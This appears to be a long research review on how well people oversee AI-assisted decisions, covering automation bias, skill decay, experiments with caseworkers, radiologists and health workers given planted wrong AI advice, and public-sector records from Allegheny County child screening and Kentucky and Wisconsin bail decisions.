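The system would correctly diagnose about 83 in 100 of the hard cases. If a physician replaced every diagnosis with their own, that number would fall to 36. On these figures, Zerilli and colleagues are right that general doctors should not routinely substitute their own answer for the system's.

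But a reviewer can leave some of the system's answers unchanged. Suppose the physician could also solve 36 percent of the 17 cases the system got wrong, or about six. Reviewing would then raise accuracy as long as the physician changed fewer than six of the 83 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. A person who is much less accurate than the system overall can therefore still improve the result, if they know when to step in.

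Both parts of that are optimistic. Cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for the physician too, and confidence does not reliably indicate when to intervene. Microsoft's comparison cannot settle either point because it measured the physicians and the system separately. Estimating d and f would require showing physicians the system's diagnoses and recording what they changed.

The comparison is also narrower than the headline figures suggest. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. Neither took part in the study. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Specialists might therefore still add something, but for general doctors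 the gap is too large to dismiss.

### What a weaker checker can still add

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful when they have information that the AI lacks. A patient may forget to mention a medicine, or a nurse may notice that a sample carries the wrong name. In a benefits appeal, the claimant may explain at the hearing that the date on an employer's letter is wrong. An AI that works from the written file will reason correctly from the wrong date, and a second AI with the same file will probably reach the same conclusion.

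A limited override may suit errors of this kind. The referee could correct the date and rerun the tool, without rewriting legal reasoning that the tool handles better. This keeps d high for factual errors and f low for everything else. It works only if the reviewer has a source of information outside the file, so an office that replaces hearings with a review of drafts loses much of the advantage.

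Zerilli and colleagues favour a similar division of work, with computers doing the parts that need calculation and speed, and people doing the parts that need empathy and judgement. Their advice to bar staff from interfering fits a task such as adding up a claimant's earnings. It fits less well where a statute gives the decision to an official, and the same guide warns that uncritical reliance on an algorithm is probably unlawful in that case. The other reasons for human involvement, such as giving the claimant a hearing and having someone answer for the result, remain however accurate the system becomes.

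Someone must also do the work when the system fails. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective: taking over when the AI reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. The third is difficult when the AI is highly accurate, but people must still be able to take over, and they will need skills they have had little reason to use while relying on the AI.

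### Doing well during practice and learning to last

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task during practice, from learning, which is the lasting change that shows up later and in new conditions. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of evidence that people can improve quickly in practice and retain little, or seem to progress slowly and retain a lot.

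In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled 81 percent, and those who had practised remembering recalled 75 percent. A week later, the figures were 42 percent and 56 percent.

Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls conditions like the recall exercise "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down during practice but improve what they retain. Other examples are spacing sessions out and mixing different kinds of problem. The learner has to be able to overcome the difficulty. A new referee who gets an impossible case and no feedback will struggle without learning much.

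An AI draft removes many of these difficulties. The trainee no longer has to recall the relevant rule or decide which facts matter, and the finished ruling looks good from the first week. Managers who judge progress by those rulings are measuring how well the trainee performs with the tool. To measure learning, they would have to test the trainee without the tool, after a delay.

People remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, so Bainbridge worried that a control-room display that is very easy to read might teach an operator less about the plant. A well-written summary of a benefits file might likewise teach its reader less about the case.

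### Handing the work to a tool

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) explains that people decide whether to offload a task partly by judging how well they would do it unaided. That judgement can be wrong. Someone who underrates their memory may write a shopping list for items they would have remembered. A referee who underrates their skill at legal research may likewise stop doing it, and then cannot find out that they were good at it.

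Offloading also has benefits. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, found that people remembered a new list of words better if they had first saved the previous list to a computer, apparently because they no longer had to keep that list in mind. Someone who uses a drafting tool could spend the time and attention it saves on questioning witnesses more carefully. Whether this happens depends largely on the employer, who may assign more cases instead.

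### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, is the best-known summary of skill decay. This meta-analysis combines 189 data points from 53 articles. Decay was negligible just after training and grew with time. After more than a year without practice, average performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations. An average person would then perform at about the level of someone in the bottom tenth at the end of training.

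Skill decayed more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on tasks that required speed. Both results are a concern for work such as legal decision-making, which is mental and depends on accuracy.

The figure of 1.4 is still a poor forecast for an experienced official. In many of the studies, people learned a new task and then stopped practising it entirely. A referee with twenty years' experience has learned the work far more thoroughly, and practice beyond the point of first success slows decay. Most referees would also keep using some of the skill, because they would still hold hearings and read law.

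Lost skill can also come back. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish how easily a person can recall something now from how well they have learned it. Recall can fall sharply while the learning remains, so people usually relearn a rusty skill faster than they first learned it. A trainee who never learned the skill has nothing to recover, so the case for regular practice is strongest for trainees, even though experienced staff have more skill to lose.

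When the tool is much better than the person, practising without it means worse decisions for claimants or patients. Zerilli and colleagues warn against handing control back and forth between a person and a machine of very different ability. Office staff can avoid this problem by deciding old, closed cases without the tool and comparing their answers with the final outcomes on appeal. Mistakes on closed cases harm no one, and a set of old files is much cheaper than a flight simulator.

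### The calculator objection

People have given up many skills without regret. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and schools have let students use calculators for much long arithmetic. If losing these skills did no harm, perhaps officials can stop writing rulings too.

Research on calculators supports part of this argument. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies. Average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved at pencil-and-paper work too. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 later studies. When students took tests without calculators,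 the results were mixed, but calculator use had not hindered their skills.

These findings count against the idea that any tool that does part of a task must weaken its user. But they come from classrooms where teachers usually kept teaching the underlying mathematics, so they do not show what happens when that teaching stops. The fourth-grade result fits the worry that a tool does the most harm while a learner is still acquiring the basics, though the later review did not repeat it.

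Calculators also differ from AI drafting tools in how they go wrong. A calculator almost never makes a mistake with the numbers it receives, so the main danger is a typing error. A student can catch many of those by estimating. For example, 48 times 52 should be about 2,500, so an answer of 24,960 must be wrong. Estimating is easier than long multiplication, and schools can keep teaching it after they drop the harder skill.

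A legal draft has no equally simple test. To notice that a ruling has misapplied the rule on leaving a job for good cause, a referee has to know the rule and work out how it applies to the facts, which is most of the work of writing the ruling. Software can reliably check formatting and standard paragraphs, so an agency can safely let staff forget how to produce them, but it has much less reason to let them forget how to weigh two conflicting accounts of why someone left a job.

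## Experiments on people who check AI advice

Offices usually don't know which AI outputs are wrong, so they can't tell how many errors their reviewers fix or how many correct outputs their reviewers make wrong. Experimenters can measure both by mixing wrong advice with correct advice and recording how people respond to each. Some have tested students or online volunteers, and others have tested officials, caseworkers and doctors on tasks close to their own work.

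### Dutch officials and selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to algorithms in public decisions, and whether they do so mainly when the advice fits a stereotype. In the first experiment, citizens saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias.

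*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The physicians did not defer more to the AI than to the human expert, but they may have deferred too much to both.

The second experiment repeated the first and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, means that human review can add discrimination to a system that has none, because a reviewer might accept a low score for a minority teacher but question the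 same score for another teacher.

In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants did a similar task. They showed no automation bias and, unlike the citizens, no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants' training and experience could also explain why they differed from the citizens, and a single experiment cannot show how long such alertness lasts.

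*'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. An officer with good judgement may therefore reject faulty advice, but a fair system will do little to correct a biased officer who accepts only advice they already agree with.

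### Caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, but don't decide claims. Many work across a dozen or more programmes, so they can't be experts in every set of rules.

Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The researchers based the questions on errors found in official reviews of SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. Thirty-one caseworkers worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion next to each question. The researchers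 chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong. Some caseworkers saw suggestions that were right 53 percent of the time, and others saw suggestions that were always right.

Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent of the questions correctly on average. Even the weakest chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate) raised that to 57 percent, and the best (96 to 100 percent accurate) raised it to 76 percent.

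Caseworkers did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion. Unaided caseworkers got 38 percent of these right. A correct suggestion raised the figure to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5 percent, slightly worse than random guessing. On the easy questions, unaided caseworkers were right 75 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion cut that accuracy by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up a correct answer they would have reached alone.

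These figures look bad for human checking when put into the review formula. Caseworkers reached the right answer after 18.5 percent of wrong suggestions and a wrong answer after 27 percent of correct ones. At those rates, their review would improve on a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot was right less than about 41 percent of the time. This threshold is probably too low for everyday work, because the 35 questions were harder than the test as a whole. But the real chatbot that inspired the trial, built by the company Nava, scored 85 percent on the study's questions.

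The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. This fits algorithm aversion, although caseworkers who ignored a suggestion may have trusted their own answer more. Caseworkers' scores levelled off while the chatbot's accuracy kept rising, a gap that Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

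Caseworkers relied on the chatbot too much in some cases and too little in others because they could not tell how good it was. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between its perceived and actual accuracy. They reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Telling such people to trust the chatbot less would prevent some errors and cause others.

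Caseworkers in the trial were asked not to look anything up, so it tested what they could judge from memory, although in their normal work they could open the policy manual. They said that only about half the questions resembled situations they met day to day. In addition, 37 percent of them failed a demanding attention check.

### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers would resist an AI that makes accurate predictions but discriminates. This is the European Commission experiment that the EDPS cites.

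The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

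In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade, with plus and minus signs to show how each characteristic contributed. The researchers told the professionals whether their AI used gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

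The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their review did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Before choosing, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to favour their own nationality. Their choices matched these preferences about as closely with an AI as without one.

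Overseers followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, but someone who ignored the advice could still agree with it about half the time, because there were only two applicants to choose from. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, wrote at an earlier stage that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". The experiment is therefore weak evidence that overseers defer blindly to AI, and better evidence that they do not reliably favour a fair system over an unfair one, even when they know which one they have.

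The payment gave them no reason to do so. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and the fair models were less accurate than the generic ones (about 85 percent versus about 91 to 92 percent). In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

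The experiment simulates private hiring and lending. A benefits official has no profit to protect and has a legal duty to treat claimants equally, and the Dutch civil servants' results suggest that officials may behave differently. But a public agency can have its own interests, such as cutting fraud or clearing a backlog, and its staff may also put these first.

### Experienced readers

If checking needs skill, experienced people should resist wrong advice better than beginners. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the scale that doctors use for breast images. The suggestions supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

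| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as beginners, which supports the argument that checking needs skill. However, even they rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

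An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few readers and the cases were chosen to include many errors. The same problem could arise in a benefits office that uses AI to flag suspect files, because staff may assume an unflagged file is sound.

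Measured experience is a better guide to how well someone will check AI advice than a feeling of familiarity with the subject. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot to find information. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants who said they knew the topic better did worse, as did those who trusted the chatbot more. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly related to test scores. If an agency lets staff decide which drafts to check, the most confident people may check the least.

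### The chatbot's voice

The same advice can be more or less persuasive depending on who seems to be giving it. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested this in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers, known as ASHAs, support mothers and newborns, often with limited training and little supervision.

The researchers showed health workers mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots that differed in name, picture and wording. *Info-Bot* gave plain information. *ASHA-Bot* reported what most local health workers did. *ASHA-Friend-Bot* told stories about a fellow worker, and *Health-Dept-Bot* cited official guidelines. Half of the advice was wrong, and the workers said whether they would follow each piece.

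On routine questions with clear answers, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers followed 84.7 percent of correct advice and 58.7 percent of wrong advice. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth, they followed 61.7 percent of wrong advice. These figures are averages across chatbots, and the differences between chatbots were very large.

| Chatbot | Correct advice followed (routine) | Wrong advice followed (routine) | Wrong advice followed (harder) |
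|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 81.8% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| ASHA-Bot | 86.7% | 57.1% | 80.0% |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 75.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 90.5% | 9.1% | 7.1% |

Workers said the friendly chatbot felt like a colleague confirming what they already thought, so they agreed quickly. The official tone made some of them slow down and compare the advice with their training. One recalled already knowing the right answer but spotting the mistake only because the official style prompted the comparison.

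The percentages are based on very few answers. The 9.1 percent for *Health-Dept-Bot* works out to one acceptance in eleven. The result may also depend on the workers' government training, which meant they could recognise a false statement about government guidelines. An official voice might have the opposite effect on a new benefits officer who has never learned the rules and trusts what the department says about them.

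The safest chatbot, *Health-Dept-Bot*, was also the least popular. When workers chose between two chatbots, they picked it in 18 percent of its comparisons and *ASHA-Friend-Bot* in 87 percent. Some said they would feel judged if they asked the official chatbot about sensitive subjects. An agency that chose a chatbot by staff preference would probably have bought the one that misled staff most, but staff might not use the safer one at all.

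### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who isn't sure can ask for another document or consult a colleague, but only if they recognise their doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments testing this. The 3,132 online participants were asked six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them.

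The questions were about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mainly on online text was likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Several stronger models often answered correctly, though they all failed on the hardest question. The researchers chose such questions to separate the effect of having advice from the effect of having good advice. If the AI were usually right, following it could be sensible, and a drop in "I don't know" answers would be hard to criticise.

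In one of the experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those who could ask for AI advice. Across the later experiments, in the groups that earned nothing for accuracy, 27.5 percent of answers were correct without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Some participants with AI must therefore have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, not only to questions they would have declined. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

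Participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Anyone used to chatbots that get simple facts right had some reason to believe the answers, and participants had no file to check them against. The experiment shows how easily an AI's answer can make people less doubtful, but it doesn't measure how much harm an ordinary, mostly accurate assistant would do. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

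### People and AI together

In a meta-analysis of many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Many of the experiments used older, weaker systems, so the result is partly out of date. If the pattern holds, though, human involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

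Later results are mostly consistent with these findings. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The Los Angeles caseworkers improved much more with their chatbot, but still did much worse than its best versions.

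Results have been better in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readings. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own performance.

Sánchez suggests the difference comes from how easily people can check the output. Screening software marks a spot on an image, and the radiologist can look at that spot. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one independently. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it implies that an AI that points to page 14 of a claimant's file would be easier to supervise than one that drafts the whole ruling.

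### Judging first

The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. All participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this. They answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, and could change their answers.

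Participants were still misled even though they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's argument. When they received no feedback on their answers, an AI that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for an AI that always argued for the right one. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse if they had seen the AI's argument first.

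Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forms of "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept advice. One asked for the person's own answer first, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed the AI's answer only on request. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing the advice with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs were also most helpful to people who generally enjoy mental effort. Jones and colleagues similarly found that such people were the best at resisting persuasion, so cognitive forcing may be least helpful to the reviewers who need it most.

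### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations did little to help people judge AI advice in these experiments. In *‘Just like I thought’*, they did not change how much the Dutch police officers trusted recommendations. The hiring and banking professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, even though they had a plain warning and could see exactly how much gender had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the system reached it. A persuasive explanation can also increase trust in a wrong answer.

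Gosciak and colleagues think word-for-word quotations from policy documents might work better, because a caseworker can compare them with the chatbot's answer. They are testing whether the quotations raise accuracy. Checking the quotations would take time that many caseworkers don't have. The researchers are wary of general warnings about a chatbot's limits, which could make people reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

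There is less evidence on training. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received ordinary suggestions from a language model, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors, but because all the physicians had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. An agency can't safely assume that reviewers will catch errors because they have completed a course.

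### Feedback and payment

Feedback worked better in Jones and colleagues' experiments. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently helpful AIs persuaded them 67 percent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones only 21 percent. Participants mostly began with high trust and lowered it when they saw the AI fail.

These were the easiest cases to learn from, because the AI was either always right or always wrong. In the first experiment, some participants had an assistant that was right half the time. There was mixed evidence that they trusted it less than the one that was always right, and they did not trust it significantly more than the one that was always wrong. Feedback on good performance also carries a risk, because after four correct answers in a row, the helpful AI could still persuade people of a false one. A drafting tool that is usually right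 could earn trust in the same way.

Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. A benefits office may learn it only months later, and only if the claimant appeals. An agency could have a second official decide a sample of cases independently and send the results to the first, but this would take staff time. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the Commission's experiment did not test that proposal.

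In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy. These participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Correct with AI: unpaid → paid | "I don't know" with AI: unpaid → paid | "I don't know" without AI: paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 21% |
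| AI on request, reminder of payment at each question | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 41% |
| AI shown automatically, same reminders | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 39% |

Payment led people to ask for AI advice less often when they had the choice, and they gave more correct answers. But they were still less accurate than people without AI, and far less willing to say "I don't know". Larger payments might have a greater effect. A public agency would struggle to copy the scheme because it would need to know the right answers and avoid rewarding officials for choosing only easy cases. It would be more practical to stop penalising officials for the time they spend on difficult cases.

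### From a short task to a real caseload

Most of these experiments used error rates far higher than an agency would accept. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, and Wadhwa and colleagues made half of the advice wrong. Researchers need many errors to get usable results from a short session. Real reviewers may go weeks without seeing an error, and research on rare targets suggests they would then miss a larger share of them. The frequent errors in the experiments also gave participants more chances to become suspicious, but some participants still did not.

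Other differences give real reviewers an advantage over the people in these experiments. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question, with or without a chatbot, and could not consult the rules. Nevada's referees should have far longer for each draft and will already have heard the claimant. Real decisions also matter more than a ten-cent penalty, and an official may have to defend one to a supervisor or a court. But real reviewers may also face pressures that these experiments left out, such as 40 more files waiting, a daily target or a manager who dislikes overrides.

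Short tasks also don't show what happens as people get used to a tool. The caseworkers' agreement with their chatbot didn't change significantly over 45 questions, but over several months they might learn where it fails, start to accept all its answers, or stop using it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles that accompanied the trial. A single session also can't measure whether people lose the skill to do the work alone.

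The Swedish screening trial avoided many of these problems by randomising real patients and later counting the cancers that screening had missed. A benefits agency could similarly assign appeals at random to referees with and without AI drafts. Other referees would then decide a sample of the same appeals without seeing the drafts or the first decisions. The agency would need many cases, because an accurate tool produces few errors to study.

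## Records of public-sector systems in use

An agency's records, unlike most experiments, show how trained staff handled the cases of real families, defendants and job seekers under a normal workload, when mistakes had consequences.

Those files have a serious gap, because a decision often determines whether anyone learns if it was right. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Economists call this the selective labels problem. A judge who jailed nearly everyone might see very few failures to return to court, so counting those failures is a poor way to compare judges. Researchers have found several methods for dealing with the problem, each with its own assumptions.

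### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of some reports. For the rest, which are mostly about neglect, call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. The tool's first version also flagged a case for investigation if it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case.

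After the launch, the county found that a fault had made the tool read parts of some families' histories as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others were too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw. The fault made it possible to study errors that would have been unethical to plant on purpose.

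Allegheny's screeners treated families with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had simply obeyed the tool. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose score was lower than it should have been, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so their findings are fairly independent evidence that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

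Screeners did less well when the tool raised a false alarm. They sent 66 percent of all flagged cases for investigation, and 57 percent of the cases the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, and a cautious screener may accept an unnecessary visit to avoid leaving a child in danger. But in a later analysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also found a slight automation bias in flagged cases. The rule on supervisors' approval may have contributed, because disagreeing with the tool took more work than agreeing.

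### What the screeners could see

The screeners had heard the allegation and could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. A reviewer who received only the score could not have noticed the fault.

The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later would do as well, which is the worry about never-skilling, but they cannot answer this because their data end in 2017. They also point out that the tool did not explain its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the original records.

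The study does not show that any screener realised the tool was broken. Screeners who read the file and formed their own view would have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault. The result for the family is the same either way, but the difference matters to the county because a fault can continue for months if staff work around it without reporting it.

### Racial gaps with and without the tool

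Researchers later studied whether the Allegheny screeners' overrides were fair. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9 percent with the screeners and would have been 20 percent under the tool alone. When the county supplied updated data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis and the main findings held.

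Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Beforehand, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool narrowed that gap by about 3 points, and it roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months, a reduction of about 1.7 points. Most of the change came from high-risk cases, where the tool made investigation the default.

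Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable. Fogliato and colleagues had found no significant change in disparities after the launch. Sample size may explain the difference, since Rittenhouse and colleagues had nearly 80,000 reports and the original 2020 study had fewer than 12,000.

Cheng's and Rittenhouse's findings are compatible, because screeners can reduce a disparity that the tool would have produced alone while the tool reduces one that screeners used to produce. A randomised experiment elsewhere supports the second effect. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers access to a risk score for some cases and not others. Access reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children, although the estimates are imprecise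 because few families were Black. Access also reduced the number of children who later went to hospital with injuries.

Whether an override was correct depends partly on what the screener was trying to achieve. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes, such as removal from home, better than the screeners did. But in interviews, screeners described aims that the tool did not measure. A screener may reasonably close a high-scoring case if the score reflects old history and the new allegation is minor.

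### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Bail judges in the US decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many receive a score for the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime. An accurate score can fail to improve decisions, since judges may ignore it or already know the information it provides. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such scores have had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

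A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and reformers hoped it would greatly reduce the number of people in jail. Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, found in 2018 that judges changed their decisions, but releases rose only slightly and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Judges in Kentucky saw defendants' risk scores before a law took effect in June 2011. After that, they also received a recommendation of lenient bail when the score fell below a cut-off. Albright (2023) used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. For cases near the cut-off, a recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent, although it gave judges no new information about the defendant's risk.

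Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed an official recommendation is easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime. Reviewers may therefore follow advice they privately doubt, and training them to spot errors would do little to change that.

The recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Albright's earlier work attributed this to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more often, and to judges overriding low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. This resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiment with citizens, although the bail decisions affected people's freedom.

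Albright and Stevenson largely avoid the problem of missing outcomes by studying bail terms and releases, which courts record for every defendant. Their results therefore show how judges' decisions changed, but not whether those decisions became more accurate.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kosuke Imai, a statistician at Harvard, and colleagues ran what they describe as the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in criminal justice. In randomly chosen cases, a Wisconsin judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of risk scores, with a bail recommendation. The judge decided the other cases without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

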